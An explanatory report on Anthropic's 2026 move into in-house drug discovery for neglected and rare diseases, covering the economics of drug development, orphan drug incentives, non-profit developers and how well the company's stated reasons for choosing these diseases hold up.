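# Why Anthropic chose neglected diseases for its in-house drug discovery programs

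## What Anthropic announced, and what it has disclosed since

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and, given access to other software, carry out multi-step tasks. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to MedCity News. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said it would look for new medicines itself, starting with neglected diseases, as well as selling Claude to drug companies.

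In the broad sense, a disease is neglected when it gets little drug development relative to the harm it does because the expected return is too low. Some neglected diseases are infections common among poor people in warm countries. Others are rare diseases, which US law defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The first two diseases Anthropic chose, which it did not name until October, are rare childhood muscular dystrophies.

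### The announcement of 30 June 2026

Anthropic made the announcement at an event in San Francisco. Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists among the speakers the chief executives of Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb and the head of research at Genentech. Anthropic wants large drug companies like these as customers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, and Jonah Cool, who runs its life sciences partnerships, presented the drug programs. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) quotes Kauderer-Abrams as saying, "We've decided to start running some drug programs ourselves."

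Anthropic made the statement a little over an hour into the recording of the event. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company would research treatments for diseases that drug and biotechnology firms consider unprofitable, and that it would concentrate on preclinical work, which is everything before the first test in people. Anthropic's reasons included its mission, the practice its staff would gain and the wish not to compete with its own customers. The Decoder mistakenly calls that mission "nonprofit". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests.

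Accounts of the event differ slightly on scope. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026), which relies on reporting by the health news site STAT, reports that the company will start with rare and neglected diseases, while The Decoder and The Verge mention only neglected ones. Nobody reported a specific disease, a budget or a timetable. The Verge asked Anthropic which diseases it would take on first, and whether it would find partners for laboratory work, animal testing, clinical trials or manufacturing, but got no reply. Kauderer-Abrams did not tell the audience what the company would do with any promising drug it found. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, also noted this omission and concluded that Anthropic was positioning itself to look like a drug developer to the companies it sells to, without really being one.

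Most of the coverage appeared in July, but WTOP's article of 9 July and ASCO AI in Oncology's of 24 July are both about the 30 June announcement.

### Claude Science

Anthropic announced the drug programs on the same day it released Claude Science, a software workbench for scientists, in a test version for paying subscribers. Claude Science runs on the existing Claude models and adds connections to databases and programs that biologists already use, more than 60 according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026).

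A scientist types a request in ordinary language. A coordinating agent (a copy of the model working on a task by itself) plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialist agents, which search databases of proteins, genes and chemical compounds and write the analysis code. If the job needs more computing power, the software requests permission to send the work to the laboratory's own machines or a rented service. A separate agent checks citations and calculations. Each figure comes with the code that produced it and a record of the steps, so others can repeat the work.

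Manifold Bio, a company that designs medicines to act in only one organ, used the workbench to pick the targets for its latest experiments. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist who studies brain tumors at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that the workbench cut the time for one kind of genetic analysis to about a tenth, and his group checked the results independently. Other researchers told The Scientist that it made occasional mistakes, which they had to check for carefully, and the software could not read paywalled papers.

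Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to health care and life science companies, told the June audience that Claude could now "run the work" of research, not just help with it. He described the scientific method as a loop in which the experiment happens at the bench and the analysis at a keyboard. His claim is plausible for the analysis. The Decoder reported that one demonstration used Claude to go through 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and flag 32 candidates for screening by computer. But that screening comes near the beginning of drug development, and most of the time and money goes on later stages.

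### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development follows a settled order of stages, but their lengths vary a great deal between drugs, so the figures given here are rough.

Developers begin by choosing a drug target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. In an inherited disease, the faulty gene is a strong clue, but the protein it encodes may be missing altogether. Developers must then target another molecule that can make up for the loss. This stage has no typical length because it often builds on many years of university research. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, said at the June event that deciding whether a target is the right one remains one of the industry's most persistent problems, and that AI has largely not solved it.

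The next step is to find a molecule that binds to the target. Chemists can test large collections of existing compounds or design new ones. AI has made quick progress here. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months for each target.

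A molecule that binds is seldom fit to be a medicine, so developers make and test variants, looking for ones that bind more tightly, survive storage, don't clump together and don't interact with other molecules in the body. BigHat Biosciences, which works with Anthropic, tested about 1,010 variants in roughly ten weeks, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's own account. The best variant bound more than ten times as strongly as the starting molecule, and one candidate stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. Finding and improving a molecule often takes three to five years in total.

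Developers next test the drug in animals that have something like the human disease, often mice with a fault in the same gene, to see whether it helps. They then run formal safety studies, usually in a rodent and one other species, at doses well above those they plan to give people. This commonly takes a year or two. These studies are the last preclinical step, and the plans Anthropic described in June went no further.

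To begin human trials in the United States, a developer sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND). It contains the animal results, a description of how the developer makes the drug, and the plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug while doctors look for side effects and a tolerable dose. This takes several months to about a year. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in patients, perhaps a few hundred of them, and refines the dose. It can last two years. Phase 3 is larger and takes one to four years. According to the patient organization Myotonic, it is meant to confirm that the drug works, watch for harm and compare the drug with standard care. It also supplies the main evidence for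 approval. The FDA's review then takes most of a year, and further studies often continue after the drug is on sale.

Drug development can be shorter for rare diseases because trial phases may overlap or merge. The FDA also often accepts smaller trials for serious and rare conditions, since there may not be enough patients for large ones. Well before the June announcement, Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that certain rare diseases were a place to look for the first effects of AI on medicine, because the balance of risk and benefit allows a shorter development process. He also warned that even perfect tools for designing drugs would leave the other "90 steps" needed to bring one to market.

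Narasimhan put the time from a finished drug candidate to approval at about twelve years, which is longer than the stages above suggest, though developers also lose time between stages. About 60% of it, he said, is spent waiting for experiments to run their course in cells, animals or people, and the rest is spent finding information and organizing the work. He thinks AI could bring the total down to seven or eight years. That looks like a best case, because 60% of twelve years is already a little over seven, so nearly all of the other five would have to disappear. He also thinks the share of candidates that succeed could double, from about 8% to 16%.

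### What came before and after

The June announcement falls in the middle of a longer series of moves into biology.

- 20 October 2025: Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connected Claude to common laboratory software. SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as the company's first attempt at the field. Kauderer-Abrams said at the time that he wanted a meaningful share of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as already happens with coding.
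- April 2026: Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a startup of eight people, for roughly $400 million in stock. Its founders, computational biologists who had worked at Genentech, were building AI tools for choosing targets, designing molecules and planning trials.
- 30 June 2026: Anthropic announced its own drug programs and released Claude Science.
- July 2026: Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company with one full-time employee, and did not make the purchase public. In the same month it invited outside researchers to apply for rare disease grants, each worth $50,000 in free use of Claude over six months.
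- 18 September 2026: Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed that the company had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it.
- 27 October 2026: Anthropic disclosed the Mithril purchase, its first two drug programs and its research partnerships with six other organizations.
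- November 2026: CBS News reported on the drug work as part of the company's case to investors, after its shares had begun trading on the stock market.

The wet lab was less of a surprise than the Reuters headline suggests, because The Verge had reported in the week of the June event that Anthropic was hiring biologists and building laboratories. Namshik Han, a Cambridge professor who co-founded a biotechnology company, said Anthropic had approached several of his colleagues. The confirmation still matters because a company that only wanted to sell software to laboratories could have left the experiments to its customers.

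Most of what outsiders know about the programs comes from Anthropic's October disclosure, *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), and from reports based on it. The diseases are LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy and α-dystroglycanopathy, two inherited conditions that weaken the muscles. Anthropic acquired both programs when it bought Mithril, whose founder, Cody Tranbarger, had taken a treatment for one of the diseases from an idea to early results in mice in less than 18 months, using Claude to coordinate outside laboratories. Tranbarger now works for Anthropic and plans to start several more projects. Anthropic therefore settled on a category in June, and a month later bought a company already working on these two diseases rather than choosing them from scratch.

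The disclosure also gave the first date for human trials, which could begin in late 2028 at the earliest if the candidates continue to do well, according to one report. Even if the trials went quickly, approval would then come in the 2030s, which fits The Verge's estimate in July that any benefit was most of a decade away. Buntz's verdict from June looks harsher now, because Anthropic has since acquired two programs, some animal data and a laboratory. But the date does not commit Anthropic to running the trials, which are the largest expense.

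Anthropic has disclosed the least about money. It did not publish the price it paid for Mithril, as 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) points out, and it has not announced a budget for the programs. In public, it has explained the programs more as a way to learn than as a way to sell medicines. Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". The prospectus for its share sale, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, makes a larger claim to investors, that AI may cure diseases "that have plagued humanity for millennia", and includes cancer among its examples. Cancer is far from neglected, since drug companies already compete hard to treat it.

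## Why drug companies pass over some diseases

Drug companies can't pursue every promising idea, so they compare projects by the profit they expect from each. A disease that does great harm can still rank low, either because few people have it or because those who do can't pay much.

### The calculation

A developer can estimate the value of starting work on a new drug candidate with a short formula:

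Expected value = p × (N × s × m × A) − C

- p is the probability that a candidate entering preclinical work reaches the market.
- N is the number of patients in the countries where the company can sell the drug.
- s is the share of those patients who take it in a given year. Doctors miss some diagnoses, some patients do well enough on older drugs, and insurers refuse some claims.
- m is the yearly price per patient, after discounts and after the cost of making and selling the drug.
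- A is the number of years on the market, adjusted for the delay before the money arrives.
- C is what the company expects to spend on the candidate, allowing for the chance that it fails early and the spending stops.

Investors expect a return while they wait, so A counts later income for less. At a return of 11% a year, a dollar earned one year after launch is worth 90 cents at launch, and a dollar earned after twelve years is worth 29 cents. If a drug sells steadily for twelve years before cheap copies appear, then at launch those twelve years of sales are worth about 6.5 times one year's sales, so A is about 6.5 rather than 12.

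Failures and the wait for a return also raise the cost of developing a drug. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated costs partly from thousands of trial contracts that drug companies had negotiated. Direct spending averaged $173 million per new drug, in 2018 dollars. Only 8.5% of candidates that enter preclinical work reach the market, so including the cost of about eleven failures per success raises the average to $516 million. Adding the 11% return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million.

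Other estimates are higher or lower, depending on the method. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated costs from companies' reported research spending and the number of months patients spent in their trials. For 38 drugs the FDA approved in 2019, they found a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. Excluding two unusually expensive drugs lowers the mean to $950 million. They also mention a much-cited older estimate of $2.8 billion, which relies on confidential company figures that outsiders can't check.

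The $879 million already includes the cost of failures, so subtracting it from revenue multiplied by p would count that cost twice. The cost to subtract for a single candidate is 8.5% of $879 million, or about $75 million. A candidate is therefore worth starting if a successful drug would bring in about $135 million a year for twelve years, after the costs of making and selling it.

### Three worked examples

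The examples use the average success rate and cost from Sertkaya and colleagues for all three diseases, so only revenue differs. The patient numbers, shares and prices are assumptions.

| | Common disease | Rare disease | Tropical disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (N) | 10 million | 3,000 | 20 million |
| Share treated each year (s) | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Net price per patient per year (m) | $2,000 | $100,000 | $2 |
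| Net revenue per year | $1 billion | $90 million | $10 million |
| Value of twelve years' sales at launch | $6.5 billion | $584 million | $65 million |
| The same, times 8.5% | $552 million | $50 million | $6 million |
| Expected spending (C) | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Expected value | +$477 million | −$25 million | −$69 million |

Drugs for common diseases can bring in more than a billion dollars a year. Drugs based on semaglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity, had sales of about $21.6 billion in 2024, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*.

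The other two projects lose money for opposite reasons. The drug for the rare disease sells at a high price but has too few patients. The company can't find more patients, but it could break even by raising the price to about $150,000 a year. The drug for the tropical disease has plenty of patients but brings in very little from each. To break even at $2 each, the company would need to treat 68 million people a year, more than three times the number who have the disease. Alternatively, it would need to earn $27 per patient above its costs, in countries where many programs against such diseases depend on donated medicines.

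The rare disease drug also comes much closer to breaking even. Mulcahy and colleagues assumed that investors want a return of 8.1% a year rather than 11%. At that rate, the drug's sales are worth about $675 million at launch, just short of their median cost of $708 million. Trials for rare diseases also tend to be smaller than average, which could lower the cost enough to close the gap. No such adjustment would make the tropical project break even. Infection drugs are the cheapest kind to develop in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, at $379 million including failures and capital, but recovering even that would take about $58 million a year, nearly six times the revenue in the example.

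Cheaper research therefore helps the rare disease project much more than the tropical one. Preclinical work accounts for only 7% of direct spending on a successful drug, but 40% of the full cost once failures and the cost of capital are included. The share rises because every candidate that fails later has also gone through preclinical work, and money spent at that stage is tied up longest. If preclinical work cost nothing, the full cost per approved drug would fall to about $526 million. The rare disease project would then make a small profit, but the tropical one would still lose most of its investment. This matters for Anthropic because its announced plans concentrate on preclinical work.

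A tropical disease drug can be unprofitable even after someone has paid for all the research. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, cites sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that tsetse flies spread and that is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s, doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug, eflornithine, existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit.

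A company may also pass over a drug with a positive expected value. A large company has a limited number of scientists and trial staff, and if it can put them on a project worth $477 million, it will probably ignore one worth $5 million. Some diseases go without drugs that would cover their costs because drugs for other diseases would earn more.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 21 neglected tropical diseases and groups of diseases. Most are infections, such as sleeping sickness, leprosy, dengue and river blindness, but the list also includes snakebite. They affect about 1 billion people, according to WHO's *Brief outline* (2026). *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Cullinan, 2026) gives 1.41 billion as the number affected in 2024, but WHO uses that figure for people who need some intervention, which can include preventive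 tablets for people who aren't ill.

WHO calls these diseases neglected because they have historically received little attention and money, though many of them have treatments. More than 880 million people received treatment in 2024, and twelve manufacturers donate 19 kinds of medicine. For those diseases, the difficulty is often getting the drugs to patients, or that the available drugs are old and have side effects.

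G-FINDER, a yearly survey of research funding run by the research organization Impact Global Health, covers a wider group of diseases, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which aren't on WHO's tropical list. Its 2019 edition covered 36 diseases, according to the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit drug developer. The survey counts money, so it has no total for people affected. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put worldwide research funding for these diseases at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Funding fell by almost another $97 million in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*. For comparison, the drug industry invests well over $100 billion a year in development.

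Rare diseases are far more numerous, and most are genetic. *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap* (Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that there are from about 3,500 to more than 8,000 of them, together affecting some 350 million people. It also sorts 5,257 rare diseases, excluding cancers, by how far research had advanced. Half had scientific publications but no clinical trial. Another 36% had reached at least one trial, and 7% had a drug candidate with official rare disease status in the European Union. Only 2.5% had a drug approved there.

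That last figure is probably somewhat low, because the researchers excluded 542 diseases whose milestones occurred in an unusual order, and some of those may have approved drugs. Even if all of them did, the share would be under 12%. The usual estimate is that about 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment.

These groups overlap. US law defines a rare disease by its number of patients in the United States, so an infection that affects millions of people in Africa can qualify. The two muscular dystrophies in Anthropic's programs, however, are neglected only in the rare-disease sense. They are not on WHO's list, and G-FINDER does not track them.

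### How US law changes the sum

The main American incentive is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Orphan drugs are drugs for rare diseases, so called because no company had taken them on. The act originally covered drugs whose US sales would not cover their development costs. According to *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs*, Congress added the 200,000-patient limit in 1984 so that a developer no longer had to show it would lose money.

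A drug that qualifies gets seven years of exclusivity after approval. During that time, with a few exceptions, the FDA may not approve the same drug from another company for the same use. In the formula, this protects the price and the years on the market. It helps most when a drug's patents are weak or close to expiring, and adds little when they are strong.

The act also gives developers a tax credit, now 25% of what they spend on human trials, with nothing for preclinical work. Human trials make up roughly half of the full cost in most of the fields that Sertkaya and colleagues studied, so the credit could cut their $879 million estimate by at most about $120 million. A company without profits can't use the credit immediately because it has no tax bill to reduce.

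Another incentive, the priority review voucher, works like a prize. When the FDA approves a drug for certain neglected diseases, it gives the developer a voucher that shortens the review of another drug, usually by about four months. The developer may sell the voucher. A large company with a likely best-seller will pay a lot for it, because every month of earlier sales is valuable and a few months' lead over a competitor can be worth even more.

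Congress created the vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007 and later added a program for rare childhood diseases. The tropical program has no end date, but the childhood program must be renewed, and Congress let it lapse in late 2024. A law signed on 3 February 2026 restored it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). It now runs through at least 2029.

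Prices for priority review vouchers (PRVs) have stayed high since the program's renewal. *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV* (Salgaller, 2026) describes a $205 million sale in February, after the approval of a treatment for Menkes disease, in which the body can't handle copper properly and infants often die within three years. In April, Rocket Pharmaceuticals received $180 million for a voucher it had earned with a gene therapy for a rare immune disorder. BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) took the sale as a sign that the going rate remained above $150 million. The sale gave Rocket enough cash to last into the second quarter of 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*.

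If the rare disease in the example affects children, a $180 million voucher raises the value of a successful drug from $584 million to $764 million. Adding the full tax credit makes the project roughly break even. For the tropical disease, the voucher is worth almost three times as much as twelve years of sales, but the voucher and sales together still don't cover the average cost of a drug against infections.

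Vouchers also affect negotiations between companies and non-profit developers. DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019) explains that when a company licenses a compound to DNDi for a neglected disease, both sides normally treat the compound's commercial value for that disease as close to zero. But if an approval could earn a voucher, they negotiate how to share the proceeds.

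Anthropic can't count on one for its first two programs. Both diseases begin in childhood, but approval would not come until the 2030s. The childhood program may have ended by then unless Congress extends it again.

### Where the profit in rare diseases stops

Drugs for rare diseases are now a large business, which seems to contradict the idea that companies neglect them. Liu and colleagues studied 36 drugs that earned childhood disease vouchers between 2017 and 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Worldwide sales averaged $363 million in the first year for the 26 drugs with figures, and $621 million in the second year for the 22 with figures. *Mapping the rare disease paediatric clinical trial availabilities in Europe* cites an older forecast that orphan drugs would reach 20% of the world's prescription revenue by 2024.

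Even after production and selling costs, sales like these are likely to exceed the $135 million a year needed to break even. The averages leave out every candidate that failed, and a few very successful drugs may account for much of the total. But they show that a high price can make up for having few patients. Insurers and governments are more willing to pay such prices when few people need the drug, because the total cost stays manageable. Ardigò and colleagues put orphan drugs at an average of about 7% of national drug budgets in the European Union.

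The profit in rare diseases is concentrated in the more common ones. About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000, yet more than 98% of rare disease patients have one of a few hundred more common conditions, according to the *Together4RD position statement on collaboration between European reference networks and industry*. Companies will look for customers among those few hundred. In *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, Fermaglich and Miller (2023), both FDA staff, found a similar concentration in the United States over the first forty years of the Orphan Drug Act. They counted 6,340 decisions to grant a drug orphan status, but these covered only 1,079 diseases, an average of about six decisions per disease, and drugs had been approved for only 392 diseases.

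Ardigò and colleagues found 2,634 diseases that appear in publications but not in trials. They had no prevalence figure for 912 of these. Of the rest, 1,669 (97%) affect fewer than one person in a million, or fewer than about 800 people in the United States and the European Union combined. If 30% of 800 patients took a drug, it would have to earn more than $560,000 a year from each of them to break even at the average development cost. If the same share of 100 patients took it, that figure would be about $4.5 million. Smaller trials would lower these amounts, but for a disease with a tenth as many patients, development would have to cost a tenth as much to keep the amount per patient the same.

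Lack of knowledge also discourages drug development. The diseases without trials had a median of 54 publications, compared with 4,308 for diseases with an approved drug. When scientists know little about a disease, a developer has to do more basic research or accept a lower chance of success. Part of this difference is surely an effect of drug development rather than a cause, because companies publish research while developing drugs. Ardigò and colleagues describe a cycle in which knowledge attracts development and development produces more knowledge. A disease that starts with few patients and few researchers has trouble entering that cycle.

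### Non-profit developers

Around 2000, governments and charities began funding about a dozen non-profit organizations to develop medicines that companies had no commercial reason to make. DNDi, founded in 2003, is one of them. It chooses projects by patients' needs and pays for them with grants, so it doesn't have to recover its costs from sales.

DNDi owns few laboratories. It plans a project, raises the money, and arranges for companies, universities and hospitals to do most of the work. Companies sometimes donate compounds and staff time. In 2018, DNDi and a sister organization had the equivalent of 215 full-time employees, while more than 1,000 people at partner organizations worked on their projects, by DNDi's count.

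DNDi's latest success is acoziborole, a treatment for the most common form of sleeping sickness, which it developed with the French drug company Sanofi. In June 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved it for adults and children from the age of 12 who weigh at least 40 kilograms. Trials in that country and Guinea found cure rates of up to 96%, according to DNDi. Patients take a single dose by mouth, while earlier treatments require ten days of tablets or, in the most advanced cases, injections and a hospital stay. Sanofi donates the drug, so patients pay nothing.

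No company would have developed acoziborole for profit, because sleeping sickness affects few people, and those people are poor. The Democratic Republic of the Congo reported 330 cases in 2024, more than half of Africa's total. The number is small largely because earlier treatment and control work reduced cases from nearly 40,000 in 1998, and a drug that helped to eliminate the disease would have no market left.

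In 2019, DNDi expected to spend €58 million on acoziborole, including a projected €30 million for the late trials. An earlier drug for the same disease, fexinidazole, cost €55 million. Comparing these sums with the $879 million average for commercial drugs is unfair, because DNDi's figures leave out failed projects, the cost of capital, studies after approval and free help from companies. On roughly the same basis, direct spending on the average commercial drug against infections is about $79 million, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, and acoziborole's is about $65 million at 2019 exchange rates.

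DNDi estimates that an entirely new drug costs it €60 million to €190 million, including failures. The commercial equivalent is about $220 million. DNDi saves money by running trials in poorer countries and paying staff less than companies do. Its trials can also be smaller, because it takes fewer patients to show a new drug's advantage when the existing drug is poor and the new one is much better. But much of the difference from the headline figures comes from the type of disease and from having donors, who don't ask for a return, instead of investors.

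The model is vulnerable because it depends on those donors every year. Anderson reports that funding for the non-profit developers' work on neglected diseases fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation, their largest backer, cut its grants by nearly a quarter in 2024. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. Britain, the largest government funder, increased its funding by 55% in 2024 but is now cutting its overall aid budget. At a conference in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at Germany's research ministry, called the non-profit developers "an amazingly good deal" but warned that good work would no longer guarantee them funding.

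DNDi also works only on infectious diseases, mostly ones that affect poor countries. Its methods could work for a rare inherited disease, but its money and staff are committed to other diseases.

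## The reasons for the choice, and how well each holds up

The gap in the market explains why some diseases need a new developer, but not why an AI company would become one. Anthropic's executives have given three reasons: the company learns what tools the industry needs by running drug programs, it avoids competing with its customers by choosing neglected diseases, and the work fits its mission. Outside commentators have added that medical research improves the image of the unpopular AI industry. Another possible reason, based on the drug industry's record, is that drugs succeed more often when genetics has already identified the cause of a disease.

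### Learning by doing

Kauderer-Abrams put this reason first at the June event. He argued that Anthropic has to work alongside the industry to build useful tools for it, and that "there is no substitute for your own experience". Calcalist's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery* relays the remark from CNBC. In September he told Reuters that the company was expanding its laboratory work partly for firsthand experience and partly for speed.

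Anthropic's engineers write code with Claude every day, so they find its faults quickly and can judge for themselves whether a new version is better. The company had few such users in drug discovery. A drug company that buys Claude will notice where it fails, but may not want to tell Anthropic, because the failure may involve an unpublished target or a molecule it hasn't yet patented. Anthropic can see all the work in its own programs, including the ideas it drops.

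Still, a company can learn a good deal from partners. Manufacturing chemists at Enveda, one of Anthropic's six research partners, had reportedly been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, which is the kind of bottleneck Anthropic says it wants to find. Partnerships are less useful for studying how the decisions in a whole program fit together. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Kauderer-Abrams said that within a few years one person, or a handful, could run ten or twenty drug programs with the help of AI agents, an idea Anthropic could hardly test on other companies' programs.

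Learning is a fairly good reason to have some programs, but not a reason to choose neglected diseases. If learning were the only aim, the best choice would be a disease with quick and reliable laboratory tests, good animal models and several existing drugs, so that Anthropic could compare Claude's suggestions with treatments that work. Neglected diseases tend to be worse in all these respects. Scientists have also published little about many rare diseases, so a language model has little to draw on.

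If a program for an obscure disease failed, Anthropic would have trouble learning from it, because it would be hard to tell whether Claude had reasoned badly or the scientists had misunderstood the disease. This counts against the argument that a harder test is more useful because drug companies don't need much help with diseases they already understand.

Faster development is a better reason to expect rare diseases to help Anthropic learn. Kauderer-Abrams said in 2025 that some rare diseases allow shorter development. Anthropic would then learn sooner whether its early decisions were right. But this only helps if a candidate enters human trials, and the plans from June stopped before that point.

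Noam Solomon, the chief executive of the biotechnology company Immunai, made a related criticism. He told Calcalist that discovery is the easier part of the problem. The hard part is choosing the dose, patients and drug combination that will make a trial succeed, which requires biopsies, blood tests and medical records that follow patients over years. AI companies mostly don't have these data. Solomon has an interest in this argument because Immunai is building such a database, with 50,000 samples so far. But he is right that Anthropic can't learn about clinical trials from preclinical work. It is learning about them largely from Bristol Myers Squibb, which uses Claude to plan trials and estimate their chances of success, and whose main business is in large markets such as cancer.

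### Staying out of customers' way

Anthropic's executives also said that focusing on neglected diseases lets the company avoid competing directly with its drug industry customers, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. This reason does apply specifically to neglected diseases, since they are by definition the ones that drug companies mostly leave alone.

A lot of business is at stake, because Anthropic works with nine of the ten biggest drug companies, according to its prospectus, as described in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Anthropic was developing its own drugs by June 2026, but it had presented itself differently to these customers eight months earlier. In October 2025 it said it wanted to help scientists, and TipRanks contrasted it with Isomorphic Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, that develops its own drugs.

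Customers have two reasons to worry. The first is that Anthropic could release a drug that competes with theirs. Solomon said there was "no way" drug companies would work with a supplier whose tools compete with their drugs. The second is that a company using Claude for research may show it unpublished targets, failed experiments and trial plans that would be valuable to a rival. Two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters that the company has a trust problem over what it might learn from customers. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes the same reluctance to share data in other industries.

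Anthropic replies that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). Whether that is true depends on several things.

The diseases would have to be ones that no customer, or likely customer, is working on. This condition probably holds for the largest drug companies, but it doesn't strictly hold for small biotechnology companies, even in Anthropic's first two programs. BridgeBio, which specializes in genetic diseases, reported successful phase 3 results in October 2025 for a drug against limb-girdle muscular dystrophy type 2I, a form of α-dystroglycanopathy. Another small company, Modalis Therapeutics, has been developing a treatment for LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy that switches on a related gene. Anthropic's candidates may suit different patients or work alongside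 these treatments.

Anthropic would also have to stay with neglected diseases after it has good reasons to leave them, and it has not clearly promised to do so. ASCO AI in Oncology describes neglected diseases as an initial focus, and Calcalist writes that the company would focus on them "in part". The skills carry over easily, because a team that can design an antibody for a rare muscle disease can design one for arthritis. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that AI could speed up work on conditions that scientists had thought too difficult to treat, and mentioned antibodies that act on two or three targets. Large drug companies also want antibodies of this kind.

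Deutscher infers from Anthropic's reply that it may license its discoveries to drug companies, though Anthropic has not confirmed any such plan. This would fit a pattern described by Marta Zanchi, an investor at NINA Capital. She told pharmaphorum that companies offering AI for drug discovery had not done very well by selling the technology alone, and that many now develop candidates through the early stages before a drug company takes over. If Anthropic did this, its customers could also buy its drug candidates, which would remove most of its conflict with them, but it would then compete with the small biotechnology companies that sell candidates to the same buyers.

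Choosing neglected diseases doesn't resolve customers' worry about Anthropic seeing their confidential information. A company developing a cancer drug has the same secrets to protect even if Anthropic works on muscular dystrophy, and it may fear that Anthropic will later move into cancer. Claude Science helps by leaving data sets on the laboratory's own computers, but anything a scientist asks Claude to interpret must still reach the model. Customers would also need to know that the people choosing Anthropic's drug targets can't see what customers do with Claude. Kauderer-Abrams speaks publicly for both the tools and the drug programs, so outsiders can't easily tell how separate they are.

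So far customers have not left in any visible numbers. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within a month of the June event, ICON, which runs clinical trials for drug developers, agreed to give Claude to 40,200 staff. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of semaglutide, signed up for Claude Science in September. Bristol Myers Squibb was the latest of the six research partners to join, and one of its executives said the company uses Claude to analyze proprietary trial data.

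These deals count against Solomon's prediction, but they don't prove that customers trust Anthropic completely. ICON's deal mostly covers paperwork and patient enrollment, which are less sensitive than a new drug target. Companies may also use Claude for everything except their most valuable data. Switching suppliers wouldn't necessarily help, since Google's parent owns a drug developer. In *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*, EMARKETER expects partnership rather than rivalry because large drug companies have decades of research data that technology companies lack.

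This commercial reason is sensible, and it best explains why Anthropic picked neglected diseases as a category. But it applies equally to a rare muscle disease, sleeping sickness or any other disease that drug companies ignore, so it can't explain why Anthropic chose some of these diseases over others.

### Clearer biology

Choosing the right target, the problem Narasimhan described, is easier for an inherited disease caused by a single faulty gene. Scientists know what starts the disease, so they don't have to guess whether a protein found in patients' tissue is a cause or a consequence.

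In *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*, Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015) compared drugs at different stages of development to measure how much such knowledge helps. They counted a drug as having genetic support if variants in the gene for its target were linked to the disease it was meant to treat. Of drug mechanisms in preclinical work, 2.0% had such support, compared with 8.2% of those behind approved drugs. The share rises because unsupported drugs drop out more often. They estimated that choosing supported targets could double the success rate in trials.

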